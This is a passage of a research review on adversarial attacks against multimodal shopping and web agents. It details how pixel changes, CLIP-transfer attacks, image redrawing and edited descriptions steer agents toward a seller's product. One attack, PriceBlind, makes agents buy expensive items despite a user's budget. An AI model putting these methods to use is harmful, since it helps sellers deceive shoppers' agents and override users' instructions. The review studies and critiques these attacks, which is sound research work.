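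The first sum averages over the $N$ positions on the page, and $\mathbb{E}_d$ averages over possible sets of competitors $d$. $T$ and $S$ are the answer tokens and heads that the attack takes into account. The condition on the right is the usual perturbation budget.

Suppose a head divides its visual attention equally among five product pictures, so the target's share is 0.2. If the attack raises the share to 0.8, its logarithm rises from −1.61 to −0.22. Going from 0.2 to 0.5 adds 0.92, while going from 0.5 to 0.8 adds only 0.47, so the attack gains most by raising the share in heads where it is lowest. The average logarithm is also higher when attention to the target is spread across many heads than when it is concentrated in a few. Two heads with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.5, the same as two heads with 0.5 each, but their average logarithm is −1.20 instead of −0.69.

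To calculate these shares, the attack needs an answer that selects the target, but the correct place to click is unknown. Seip and Hein therefore use the reasoning that many agents write before they act. They let the model recommend any product on the page, replace that product's name with the target's, and have the model complete the text. For a Nike shoe, the model praises the design, comfort and brand, and writes that it will add the shoe to the cart. The text contains no coordinates, so it fits every position.

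Many words in such a text, like "I have successfully loaded the search results", have little to do with the pictures, so the attack keeps only the tokens that attend most to the screenshot, which together account for up to half of the total visual attention. It also ignores attention heads that give the screenshot less than 5% of their attention. It repeats both selections at every step because attention shifts as the picture changes.

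### Preparing one picture for many pages

At each step, the attack pastes the current picture into each of the five positions, computes a gradient for each and averages the five gradients. Progress is slow when this method starts from a clean picture, so Seip and Hein first run 500 steps for a single random position. The main phase takes another 2,500 steps. The two phases together need about 13,000 forward and backward passes through the model for one picture.

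The attack draws competitors from a pool of 24 pictures and replaces one of the four on the page every 50 steps. If the four never changed, the attacker's picture might work only beside them, but replacing all four at every step would make the gradients keep changing direction.

The objective also depends on the competitors, so its highest value doesn't identify the best picture. During the last 40% of the main phase, the attack saves the best picture from each block of 50 steps. It then tests these 20 candidates on pages with other competitors and keeps the one the agent selects most often.

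Seip and Hein save the finished picture as a PNG before testing it. Saving rounds the pixel values, which pushes some changes to 9/255, slightly over the budget. PNG compression loses nothing further, but JPEG compression removed most of the attack's effect.

### Results in the mock shop

Seip and Hein tested the attack on 40 fashion products with five system prompts, which are the developer's standing instructions to the agent. Three of the prompts ask for reasoning followed by an action, and two ask for the action alone. For each prompt, an agent saw each product on 25 pages, five for each position, alongside competitors that the attack had not used. The pages showed names, categories and sizes but no prices. The table gives each model's selection rate averaged over the five prompts.

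| Model | Clean picture | PRAC | Attack on the output text | Visible words "Choose this product" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.3% | 88.7% | 51.1% | 40.4% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 22.9% | 79.3% | 57.8% | 41.1% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 19.0% | 97.7% | 81.2% | 22.6% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 20.8% | 69.1% | 54.5% | 38.0% |
| **Mean** | **20.7%** | **83.7%** | **61.1%** | **35.5%** |

The attack on the output text uses the same reasoning text as PRAC but makes that text more probable instead of redirecting attention. Seip and Hein gave it the same first phase, averaging over positions and changes of competitors. Its success fell by about 80% without the averaging over positions, so much of both attacks' strength comes from preparing the picture for every position. The gap between the attacks was widest when Qwen3-VL wrote only an action, with PRAC reaching 80.8% and the attack on the output text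 32.5%, probably because making an explanation more likely helps little when the model doesn't write one.

Some of the agents' choices were far from random, even though the mean of 20.7% for clean pictures is close to what random choice among five products would give. When asked only for an action, Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL almost always clicked on the first product in the row, and each target was first in a fifth of the trials. PRAC largely overcame this bias. The visible words did not overcome it in Kimi-VL, and a shopper would notice them.

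The results for EvoCUA are less certain because it often kept scrolling instead of choosing an item, and Seip and Hein excluded those trials. With two of the reasoning prompts, this removed 38.4% of the trials with clean pictures and 30.0% of those with altered ones. If all the excluded trials had gone against the attack, its advantage in this case would shrink to 0.1 points. For every other combination of model and prompt type, the advantage would still be at least 26.9 points.

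An earlier attack, Chameleon, also varies the page during preparation, but it reached only 31.1% in this test. Seip and Hein attribute this to Chameleon changing the position and all competitors at every step. However, they ran a simplified version with a budget of 8/255, a quarter of the original, which may have weakened it. Han and colleagues also found Chameleon weak, but they suggest this is because it aims for the same written answer on every page.

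Han and colleagues' own attack, WebMirage, recalculates the target answer for each simulated page, then focuses on the tokens that the agent's software turns into a click. They report that, in 2,250 tasks on 13 public websites and a test environment, agents carried out the attacker's chosen action in 91.9% of cases on average, compared with 17.4% for the strongest earlier attack they tested. Attacks can therefore target the agent's answer even when pages change. They did not test PRAC, so its reported success rate can't be used to judge whether it is stronger than WebMirage.

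### Whether attention explains the choice

Seip and Hein checked that attention moved as intended. The target's picture received an average of 6.4% of the visual attention before the attack and 21.2% after it. The increase is much smaller than in the invented example above, but it was usually enough to put the target ahead of each competitor.

Seip and Hein also ranked the five products on each page by the attention they received. On clean pages, the chosen product's average rank was between 1.43 (Kimi-VL) and 2.19 (EvoCUA). With no connection between attention and choice, the average rank would be 3, the average of the ranks 1 to 5. Seip and Hein give this baseline as 2.5, so the connection is stronger than they claim. After the attack, the chosen product's average rank was between 1.03 and 1.30.

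This does not prove that attention alone changes the choice. The altered pixels also change the value vectors that attention passes on, so the model may recognise something different in the picture. In one of the printed conversations, Qwen3-VL chose the target, a blue striped shirt, and justified this by its "tree pattern and built-in keyboard". Seip and Hein do not test a competing picture with equally strong attention but unchanged content, which would help separate the two effects.

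### Which parts of the attack matter

Seip and Hein removed one part of PRAC at a time and prepared new pictures of 12 products for Qwen3-VL. The table gives the selection rates.

| Part removed | Reasoning prompt used in preparation | Two other reasoning prompts | Two action-only prompts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 98.6% | 98.2% | 86.0% |
| Earlier steps of the agent's session | 80.7% | 85.3% | 60.0% |
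| Selection of answer tokens | 86.0% | 90.5% | 76.5% |
| First phase at a single position | 95.4% | 95.0% | 72.7% |
| Selection of heads | 97.6% | 97.7% | 76.5% |
| All layers except the second-last | 97.2% | 93.1% | 70.2% |
| Final trial of the 20 candidates | 95.8% | 97.5% | 87.3% |

The agent's earlier steps mattered most. A picture works less well if the attacker prepares it using only the product page, without the screenshots and actions that led there. The exact steps differed between prompts, so an attacker seems to need a typical session rather than a copy of the user's. Selecting heads made almost no difference with the reasoning prompts. With only 12 products, differences of a few points may be due to chance.

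Halving the budget to 4/255 lowered the selection rate on Qwen3-VL-8B to between 36% and 64%, depending on the type of prompt. Seip and Hein did not retune the attack for this budget, and retuning might have made the drop smaller. With the full budget, the 32-billion-parameter version chose the target in 72% to 80% of trials. Qwen3.5-9B, which uses ordinary attention in only one layer out of four, still chose it in about 67%.

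### A booking site with eight listings

The mock shop made the attacker's task easier because the agent had little reason to prefer one product: every T-shirt satisfied the request, and none was cheaper or better reviewed. Seip and Hein therefore also built a copy of Airbnb's results page, showing eight London listings with prices, ratings and room types. They prepared new pictures for ten listings, so this tests whether the method works on another kind of page, not whether the same picture works on both.

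The average selection rate rose from 11.2% to 50.5%, compared with about 31% for the attack on the output text. Just over half of the gain came from Qwen3-VL, which rose from 8.8% to 89.4%. Kimi-VL rose from 13.9% to 54.1%, EvoCUA from 12.4% to 33.0%, and GLM-4.6V from 9.8% to 25.5%.

Prices and ratings may have made three of the four models harder to manipulate, but each picture also covered only 4.9% of the page, and the attack had to work in eight positions instead of five. Adding only prices to the five-product shop would separate these causes.

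### Which other models the pictures affect

Companies often build agents by retraining an open model, a process called *fine-tuning*. Seip and Hein tested this grey-box case with four fine-tuned models.

The selection rate stayed within 2.6 percentage points of the original model's on PEARL-8B and SEA-LION-v4-8B-VL, both derived from Qwen3-VL, and on GLM-4.6V-FDM. But on Cosmos-Reason2-8B, Nvidia's version of Qwen3-VL, it fell from 94.4% to 57.8% with two of the reasoning prompts and from 80.8% to 35.0% with the action-only prompts.

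Seip and Hein suggest that transfer depends on how much the fine-tuning changes the model, but they did not measure this. A seller who knows only the parent model therefore can't predict whether an attack will transfer. Alibaba's retrained ranker, for example, could behave like either group.

Asking for the same kind of product in four other ways changed PRAC's average success only slightly, by at most 1.1 points.

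A seller may not know which family of models a shopper's agent uses. For this case, Seip and Hein made a single picture to attack Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.6V and Kimi-VL together, using three times as many steps. It was 5 to 7 points less effective on Qwen3-VL and 21 to 24 points less effective on Kimi-VL than pictures made for one model.

They then tried these pictures on two commercial models. Gemini-2.5 Flash-Lite chose the target in about 25% of trials, compared with 21% to 24% for clean pictures. GPT-5.4-nano chose it in 18% to 19%, slightly less often than with clean pictures. The test covered only PRAC and two small models, so it doesn't show whether such attacks carry over to commercial models in general. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that pixel changes which alter what a picture appears to show carried over from open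 image encoders to larger commercial models, including GPT-5.4.

### Making an agent ignore the price

An attacker gains more if the agent chooses the target even when this breaks the user's instructions. Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, tested this with an attack called PriceBlind, which tries to make agents buy an expensive item when the user asked for a cheap one. The attack lowers the sum of two losses,

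$$L=L_{\text{action}}+\lambda L_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first is the negative log probability of the coordinates of the expensive item. The second changes what the item resembles:

$$L_{\text{dec}}=1-\cos(e',\bar e_{\text{cheap}})+\beta\cos(e',e).$$

Here $e$ and $e'$ are the embeddings of the item's picture before and after the change, and $\bar e_{\text{cheap}}$ is the average embedding of 500 pictures of cheap goods such as pens and plastic containers. Qian and Kang set $\beta$ to 0.5. Suppose the embedding of a clean picture of a luxury coffee machine has a cosine of 0.3 with $\bar e_{\text{cheap}}$. Its cosine with itself is 1, so the loss is 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2. If the attack raises the cosine with $\bar e_{\text{cheap}}$ to 0.7 and lowers the cosine with $e$ to 0.6, the loss falls to 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. The budget is 8/255, as in PRAC, but preparing a picture takes only 50 steps, or about 45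 seconds on one graphics processor.

Qian and Kang built 200 pages in the style of Amazon, eBay and Taobao. Each page had one item for $10 to $50 and another for $200 to $2,000. With clean pictures, agents based on the older open models Qwen-VL-Chat and LLaVA-1.6 chose the expensive item in 4% of cases. After the attack, the Qwen agent chose it in 82% of cases and the LLaVA agent in 79%. The Qwen agent chose it in 45% of cases when the attack used only the action loss, and in 39% when it used only the embedding loss. With the visible words "Best Deal", it chose the expensive item in 32% of cases.

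When Qian and Kang prepared the attack on both open models together, it also worked on commercial models from 2024. GPT-4o chose the expensive item in 41% of cases, Gemini-1.5-Pro in 39% and Claude-3.5-Sonnet in 35%, compared with 2% for clean pictures. Each model received one screenshot and answered with one click, so it had no chance to detect the price at checkout.

These figures depend on a stronger assumption than PRAC's. The attacker knows the page layout and the item's position, and so can aim at the exact coordinates. The item also has only one competitor, and the attack does not average over positions. A seller who uploads a picture to a real shop rarely knows the layout or where the item will appear. Qian and Kang acknowledge this and call their setting a controlled benchmark, so the 41% on GPT-4o can't be used to predict the effect of an ordinary upload.

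They also inspected agents' explanations from successful attacks. In 45% of these, the agent acknowledged the high price but presented the item as good value. In 30% it ignored the price, and in 25% it attributed the neighbouring item's price to the target. The wording of the request mattered more than it did for PRAC. In a separate, informal test, the attack succeeded in about 68% of cases when the user asked for an item "strictly under $50", 91% for a "budget-friendly option" and 95% for "the best deal ASAP".

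The attack's success rate fell from 82% to 52% when the agent received the page's underlying text along with the screenshot, and to 13% when it received only the text. A text-only agent can't react to changed pixels, so its rate should match the rate for clean pages, which was 4% for the screenshot agents. Qian and Kang describe these results as preliminary and do not explain this difference. Gaps of less than about ten points in their secondary tests may therefore be unrelated to the attack, but the fall from 82% to 52% is large enough to suggest that receiving the price as text helps the agent resist the attack.

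## Attacks prepared without access to the deployed model

A seller who can't download a shopping agent's weights can prepare a picture on open models and hope it also affects the agent. Researchers usually do this with CLIP, a family of open models that match images with text. The resulting pictures often change how commercial models describe the image, including models as recent as GPT-6 Astra, but they have had less effect on which product an agent chooses. In *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences*, Jiang and colleagues found that altering only the picture raised how often GPT-4.1 chose the product from 11.8% to 18.8%. In a separate test, when they rewrote only the description, GPT-4.1 chose the product in 67% of rounds, compared with the 12.5% expected by chance.

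### Why a picture made for one model can affect another

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and captions into embeddings of the same length. Its developers train both on a large collection of captioned pictures. For a picture with embedding $e$, training raises the probability of its own caption $t_i$ among all the captions $t_j$ in a batch,

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(e\cdot t_i)}{\sum_j\exp(e\cdot t_j)},$$

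and it does the same from caption to picture. After training, a photograph of a mop lies closer to "a photo of a mop" than to "a photo of a lamp". An attacker can therefore use CLIP to pull a picture towards anything that a caption can express.

Transfer is easiest to explain when the deployed VLM contains the same encoder that the attacker used. According to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), the open models LLaVA and OpenFlamingo both use a version of CLIP called ViT-L/14, so pixel changes that alter its output also alter what their language models receive. Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL have their own encoders, so the attacker has to rely on developers training similar networks on similar pictures.

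*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) states the condition in terms of gradients. If $g_T$ is the gradient of the deployed model's loss, a small pixel change $\delta$ alters that loss by about

$$\Delta L_T\approx g_T\cdot\delta.$$

The attacker doesn't know $g_T$, so they choose $\delta$ from the surrogate's gradient. Suppose all the entries of both gradients have the same size, and their signs agree for 55% of the pixel values. The helpful changes then outnumber the harmful ones by 10% of the total, so the attack reduces the loss by a tenth as much as it would using $g_T$. In the earlier example of a 640 × 640 photograph, an attack using $g_T$ multiplied the probability of the wanted answer by almost 20,000. A tenth of that reduction in the loss multiplies it by about 2.7.

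Pixel changes that exploit a peculiarity of the surrogate use up the budget without affecting the deployed model. Attackers try to avoid such changes by using several surrogates at once, because a change that works on all of them is more likely to work on other models. In Qian and Kang's price attack, pictures prepared on one open model made GPT-4o choose the expensive item in 13% of cases, compared with 41% for pictures prepared on two.

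### An early CLIP attack on web agents

Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, used four CLIP encoders to attack agents on test copies of a shop, a classified-ads site and a forum. Later papers call this attack AgentAttack. It changes a picture $x$ to maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4}\left[\cos\!\big(E_i(x+\delta),t_i^{+}\big)-\cos\!\big(E_i(x+\delta),t_i^{-}\big)\right],$$

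where $E_i$ is the image encoder of the $i$-th CLIP model, and $t_i^{+}$ and $t_i^{-}$ are its embeddings of a text the attacker wants the picture to match and a text the attacker wants it to stop matching. The budget was 16/256, about twice the usual 8/255. The attack also had to prepare the changes at a low resolution, 180 pixels, to transfer well.

Some of the agents first had GPT-4o caption each picture. The attack put the attacker's content into 38% of the captions, and these agents carried out the attacker's goal, such as adding a particular item to the basket, in 19% of tasks. Agents that worked from the screenshot without captions did so in 10% of tasks.

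To find out why screenshots were harder to attack, Wu and colleagues ran a simulation in which they varied the size of the picture and the text around it.

| Picture size / screenshot size (pixels) | Success without other text | Success beside text describing the original |
|---|---:|---:|
| 128 / 2048 | 29% | 13% |
| 256 / 2048 | 40% | 33% |
| 128 / 512 | 45% | 22% |
| 256 / 512 | 55% | 38% |

The attacks worked better with larger pictures and worse when accurate text appeared beside the picture. Shops normally print a title next to each product, so the right-hand column is closer to what a seller would face.

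### How Cross-Modal Preference Steering works

Jiang and colleagues designed Cross-Modal Preference Steering (CPS) to use more surrogates and to edit the description as well. They report a pool of 19 CLIP models, although their list contains 20. The models differ in design, training data and input size, which ranges from 224 to 448 pixels. At each step of projected gradient descent, the attack draws 12 of them at random and raises

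$$L=\lVert E(x+\delta)-t^{-}\rVert-\lVert E(x+\delta)-t^{+}\rVert,$$

which is the picture's distance from the unwanted concept minus its distance from the wanted one. The budget is 8/255.

The distance between two embeddings of length 1 is $\sqrt{2-2\cos}$. Suppose the picture of a desk lamp has a cosine of 0.22 with "Best desk lamp" and 0.20 with "Skip this". The distances are 1.249 and 1.265, so $L$ is 0.016. If the attack changes the cosines to 0.40 and 0.10, the distances become 1.095 and 1.342, and $L$ rises to 0.246.

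The attack computes each gradient on several random crops of the picture and averages the results, so that the changes survive when an agent resizes or cuts up the picture. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, measured why a single crop is a poor guide. Shifting the crop slightly changes the content of every square that the encoder turns into a token. Two crops that still shared most of their pixels had gradients with a cosine below 0.1. If the crops' gradients have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation $\bar\rho$ between their deviations from the mean, the variance of the average over $K$ crops is at most

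$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+\frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2.$$

With ten crops and a correlation of 0.1, this is 0.19$\sigma^2$, so averaging removes about four fifths of the noise.

An attacker who wants an apple to look like an orange knows which concept to add, but which concepts make an agent prefer a product is less obvious. To find them, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 propose pairs of concepts and measured how much each pair raised the probability of the target on an open model, Qwen-2.5-VL. General pairs such as "Best desk lamp" and "Skip this" worked best.

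To revise the description, CPS has GPT-4.1 make a small edit, lets the agent choose from the page, and returns that choice to GPT-4.1 as feedback for the next edit. In the joint attack, GPT-4.1 writes a new description and a new pair of concepts in each round, the attack alters the picture to match, and the agent chooses again.

CPS therefore doesn't need the agent's weights, but it needs repeated answers from the agent under attack. A seller could get these by subscribing to the same agent and showing it a copy of a results page. In CPS, the attacker also knows the shopper's request, which a real seller could only guess from common searches.

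### Whether the picture adds anything to the text

Jiang and colleagues tested CPS on pages of eight products or eight films, all of which fitted the request. They chose the target at random, so an agent that always picks something would pick an unedited target in 12.5% of rounds on average. Each selection rate in the table comes from 100 rounds.

| Model | Products, text only | Products, text and image | Films, text only | Films, text and image |
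|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 67% | 71% | 59% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 61% | 62% | 53% | 56% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-32B | 33% | 41% | 26% | 32% |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 17% | 21% | 38% | 40% |

Most of the effect comes from the text. For the two GPT models, new descriptions alone raised the selection rate to at least four times the chance rate, and in some cases to more than five times. Pixtral's 17% selection rate for products could be due to chance.

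The image contributes much less, and none of the eight gains is distinguishable from noise on its own. With 100 rounds, a selection rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 7. The largest gain in the table, Qwen's 8 points for products, has a 95% confidence interval of −5 to 21.

The eight comparisons are more suggestive when taken together. Adding the image helped in seven and made no difference in the eighth, with an average gain of 3.5 points. If all the rounds were independent, the 95% interval for this average would run from −1.1 to 8.1. However, the eight gains vary less than they normally would if the rounds were independent, perhaps because Jiang and colleagues used the same pages and targets for both versions. An interval based on the observed spread of the gains runs from 1.3 to 5.7, which would make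 the gain real but small.

Even if the gain is real, it might not come from the changes to the pixels. The joint attack generates its own descriptions instead of reusing those from the text-only attack, so its text may also have been better. Testing the joint attack's final descriptions with the original pictures would isolate the effect of the image changes.

Jiang and colleagues also tested MPMA, an older and much simpler attack that describes the product as the best of its kind. It worked almost as well as CPS on GPT-4.1, which chose the target product in 70% of rounds, but a detector caught it far more often. Both attacks worked better on the GPT models than on the other two. GPT-4.1 may favour descriptions that it wrote itself, but the MPMA results suggest that it is also more easily influenced by descriptions in general.

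### The picture on its own

In a separate experiment, Jiang and colleagues left the descriptions unchanged. It was also easier for the altered picture to succeed, because the attack added a feature that shoppers often search for, such as "marble table" or "Nike shoes", and the agent then received a request for that feature.

| Attack | Model | Clean picture | Altered picture |
|---|---|---:|---:|
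| CPS, image only | GPT-4.1 | 11.8% | 18.8% |
| CPS, image only | Qwen-2.5-VL | 6.5% | 25.3% |
| AgentAttack | GPT-4.1 | 7.06% | 8.24% |
| AgentAttack | Qwen-2.5-VL | 4.71% | 4.71% |

Jiang and colleagues don't give the number of trials, but all eight percentages are consistent with 170 trials each. If that number is right, Qwen's gain of 18.8 points is nearly five times its standard error and very unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4.1's gain of 7 points is 1.8 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

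The clean rates differ between the two attacks even for the same model, so the attacks probably weren't tested on the same pages. This weakens the comparison with AgentAttack but not the before-and-after comparison for Qwen.

Before testing product choices, Jiang and colleagues altered ordinary photographs so that models would, for example, describe a cat as a dog, and asked four models for descriptions. The attack succeeded in 70% of cases on Qwen-2.5-VL, 65.8% on GPT-4o, 62.5% on GPT-4.1 and 30% on Pixtral. These figures may overstate how often the models named the intended replacement, because a description that merely rejected the original concept also counted as a success. Still, GPT-4.1 misdescribed most of the pictures, while its product choices shifted by only 7 points.

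### TRAP: redrawing the picture

Kang, Yeon and Singh (2025), in *TRAP*, don't limit the change to each pixel. Their attack redraws the whole picture with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images by removing noise step by step. It first computes the picture's CLIP embedding $e$ and adjusts it to $e'$, so that it moves towards a text with embedding $t$, for example one that mentions "luxury" or "premium quality". Stable Diffusion then turns the new embedding into a picture $x'$. The adjustment lowers

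$$L=\lambda_1\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(x',x)+\lambda_2\big(1-\cos(e',t)\big)+\lambda_3\lVert d(e')-d(e)\rVert^2.$$

LPIPS measures visual difference using a neural network's features instead of raw pixel values. The function $d$ is a small network meant to pick out features unrelated to the text, such as the product's colour and shape. The first and third terms should therefore keep the product recognisable, while the second should make the model rank it higher.

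The attack also computes a map of the regions that matter most. Kang and colleagues say this map concentrates the edits in those regions, but the attack averages it into a single number before using it. That number can change the strength of the whole edit, but it can't direct the edit to a particular part of the picture.

Like CPS, TRAP doesn't need the target model's weights but does need many queries. After every 20 adjustment steps, it shows the new picture to the target model beside three competitors in 100 trials, with the pictures in random order. It repeats this cycle of adjusting and testing up to 20 times, so one picture can require 2,000 answers from the model.

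Kang and colleagues report a 100% success rate on LLaVA-1.5-34B, Gemma3-8B and Mistral-small-3.1-24B. They count an attack as successful if the model chose the image in more than 25% of trials, the chance rate with four candidates, so an image chosen 30% of the time would qualify. They also report that success stayed high when they raised this threshold, so the effect was probably more than marginal.

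The starting point also favoured the attack. For each of 100 photographs, Kang and colleagues first generated a deliberately unattractive version and confirmed that the model chose it less than 25% of the time. Some of TRAP's gain may therefore come from repairing this damage. They don't report whether TRAP improves on a photograph that is already good, which a seller who has one would want to know.

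TRAP's baselines are also hard to interpret. The unattractive pictures should have a success rate of zero, because they all start below the threshold, but the results list them at 14% to 21%. These figures are probably average selection rates. If the other baselines use the same measure, TRAP's 100% and the best competing attack's 36% are different quantities.

### Why two teams reached different conclusions

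In Seip and Hein's mock shop, agents chose AgentAttack's pictures in 19.7% of trials and TRAP's in 17.6%, compared with 20.7% for clean pictures. Seip and Hein conclude that attacks on CLIP embeddings do not transfer to the models they tested. They attribute TRAP's result to the often unnatural look of its pictures.

For TRAP, the two experiments differ enough to explain their conflicting results. Kang and colleagues placed four pictures side by side and asked the model to choose one by letter. In the mock shop, the target started as an ordinary product photograph, competed with other real photographs and appeared inside a full page.

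Jiang and colleagues, like Seip and Hein, found that AgentAttack barely affects product choice. In Jiang and colleagues' image-only test, it raised the selection rate by 1.2 points on GPT-4.1 and left it unchanged on Qwen-2.5-VL. The two teams' conclusions differ on whether a stronger CLIP attack would do better, and Seip and Hein did not test CPS.

| | CPS, image only | AgentAttack in the mock shop |
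|---|---|---|
| Models under attack | GPT-4.1, Qwen-2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.6V, Kimi-VL, EvoCUA |
| CLIP surrogates | 12 per step from a pool of about 20 | 4 |
| Budget | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| Concept added to the picture | a feature named in the request | general praise, such as "durable T-Shirt" |
| Change in selection rate | +7.0 and +18.8 points | −1.0 point on average |

The number of surrogates is a plausible reason for the difference, but the concepts also differ. A picture that looks more like marble better fits a shopper's request for a marble table. In the mock shop, every T-shirt fitted the request, and "durable" is hard to express in a picture.

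Kimi-VL and Qwen2.5-VL each have their own encoder, yet CPS affected Qwen2.5-VL most, so having its own encoder doesn't alone explain Kimi-VL's resistance. The size of the picture doesn't explain it either. The target covered 6.7% of the page in the mock shop, about the same share as a 128×128-pixel picture in a 512×512-pixel screenshot. At that size, Wu and colleagues' attack succeeded in 22% of cases even beside accurate text, though it had twice the budget and a different goal.

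The mock shop could also have hidden a weak effect, because a slightly more appealing picture would not overcome the bias of Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL towards the first product. But GLM-4.6V, which was less biased this way, chose AgentAttack's pictures about as often as clean ones. Seip and Hein even helped the attack by having the target model caption intermediate versions of the picture and keeping the one whose caption best matched the intended text.

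Running CPS in the mock shop, once with general praise and once with a feature named in the request, would show whether the surrogates or the concepts matter more. Until then, AgentAttack's failure doesn't prove that all CLIP attacks fail on these models. CPS's success on Qwen-2.5-VL also doesn't show that its pictures would work on newer models in the same family.

### Tests on newer commercial models

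Several studies from 2026 show that newer models still misread pictures prepared on open encoders. Zhao and colleagues improved an earlier attack, M-Attack, which pulls one picture towards another instead of towards a text. They average the gradients of several crops, add related pictures as further targets, reuse gradients from earlier steps and choose surrogates that cut images into squares of different sizes. These changes raised the success rate from 85% to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5, from 40% to 60% on GPT-6 Astra and from 40% to 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol.

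*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples from the models' ordinary web interfaces. In one, three commercial models described a picture of a panda as a dog, and in another, they described a pizza in terms of elephants. These examples were selected, so they can't be used to estimate how often such errors occur.

These results show that newer commercial models are not immune to changes prepared without access to them. They are less informative about shopping, because they measure whether a model recognises the attacker's content, usually in a picture shown on its own. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) presents another attack of this kind, tested only on captions, and warns that its method isn't designed for screenshots with a lot of text, which would include a shop's results page.

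A seller also has a different goal from the attackers in these studies. The seller needs the model to recognise a lamp and prefer it to other lamps, perhaps because it appears to be made of brass. Making the lamp look like a train would lose sales, since an agent looking for a lamp would skip it. CPS's image-only test comes closest to the seller's goal, but it used models from 2025. Repeating it on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Sonnet 5.5 would show whether the high rates of misrecognition lead to more sales.

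## Edits that people can also see, and what sellers already do

A seller can also influence a ranker with changes that anyone can see, such as a restyled photograph, a new caption, a favourable review or words printed on the picture. *Visual Persuasion* (Cherep, M R and colleagues, 2026) found that asking an image editor once for a more appealing picture raised the picture's chance of being chosen by 20 to 40 percentage points. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used text to move the last of ten Amazon products to first place in 80.3% of trials on average. The experiments closest to live services all concern text.

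### How the edits reach the ranker

The ranker receives captions, descriptions and reviews as text, along with *alt text* if the system passes it on. Alt text is the short description that a web page stores with an image for people who can't see it. VLMs can also read words printed on a photograph, so a "Best Deal" badge can affect them much as the same words in the description would. In the tests by Seip and Hein and by Qian and Kang, printed words raised the selection rate, though less than hidden pixel changes did.

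Visible edits survive processing better than hidden ones. JPEG compression removed most of the effect of Seip and Hein's pixel changes, but a mop photographed in a sunlit kitchen still appears in a sunlit kitchen after compression. However, printed words lose their effect once they are too small to read. If a system shrinks a photograph from 1,000 pixels square to 286, roughly the size that Alibaba's ranker allows, letters 20 pixels high shrink to less than 6.

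In exchange, the seller gives up concealment, because shoppers and the platform's staff can see the edit too.

### Restyling the photograph

Cherep and colleagues used 100 pictures for each of four tasks: choosing a product, a house, a hotel or a job candidate. They first asked Nano Banana, Google's image-editing model, to keep the item the same and make the picture more appealing. They then tried to improve on that edit with three search methods. One of them, Competitive Visual Prompt Optimization (CVPO), works as follows:

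1. The editor makes two versions of the picture.
2. Three judges, all running on Gemini 3 Flash, compare the versions in both orders. A vote counts only if the judge prefers the same version both times.
3. A language model uses the judges' reasons to rewrite the losing version's editing instruction in several ways.
4. The editor makes a picture from each new instruction, and the best one replaces the loser.
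5. The rounds continue until the votes are nearly even or the limit of 30 rounds is reached.

Nine VLMs, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then chose between pictures of two different items, such as two products from the same category. Each picture was an original, a version with a single edit or an optimised version. The single edit produced the gain of 20 to 40 points, and CVPO and one of the other methods often added another 10 to 30.

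For products, the winning edits showed the item in an everyday setting, improved the light, added people using it or revealed its contents. For hotels, they added plants, warm light and more luxurious furniture. When Cherep and colleagues gave the editor these themes as an instruction, the resulting pictures did almost as well as the optimised ones for hotels and houses. For products, they did worse than pictures made by simply asking for a more appealing image, perhaps because a setting that suits a lamp doesn't suit a bag of crisps.

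The models in this test saw only the two pictures, with no prices or descriptions, so appearance mattered unusually much. On a real list, another mop may be cheaper or fit the request better. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, the ranker also read prices and descriptions, which may be why commercial editing tools barely moved products.

### Whether people like the same pictures

People also preferred the edited pictures. In experiments with 154 people, participants chose the original in about 30% of its comparisons, the single edit in 56% to 62%, and the optimised version in 62% to 68%.

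The models and the participants differed more when the optimised pictures were compared with each other. In the table, the model figures are averages over the nine VLMs. A score of 50% means a method won half its comparisons.

| Search method | Models | People |
|---|---:|---:|
| CVPO | 70% | 52% |
| VisualFeedbackDescent, which keeps a new version only if it beats the current one | 60% | 48% |
| VisualTextGrad, which revises the instruction after a critic's comments | 19% | 51% |

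The models strongly preferred CVPO's pictures to VisualTextGrad's, while people liked them about equally. Cherep and colleagues warn that their human sample was too small to detect small differences, but it would probably have revealed a gap as large as the models'. The first edit seems to improve a picture for both people and VLMs, while further optimisation mostly adds features that VLMs favour.

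These preferences extend beyond the Gemini model that guided the search. CVPO's pictures won 77% of their comparisons on both GPT-5 Mini and Qwen3-VL-235B. They won less often on Claude Sonnet 4.5 (59%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (54%), which slightly preferred VisualFeedbackDescent.

In *Do Vision-Language Models Understand Visual Persuasiveness?*, Park and Kim (2025) found a related difference when they asked VLMs whether a picture persuasively supported a given message. The models answered yes more often than human raters did, and tended to treat cues associated with persuasion as sufficient evidence even when the picture didn't support the message.

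### Describing the picture in words

In *Caption Injection for Optimization in Generative Search Engine*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2025) add information from a page's picture to its text. A VLM first describes the picture's object, action and scene, for example a mop, wringing and a kitchen. A language model then adds relevant details from the page and inserts the caption where it fits.

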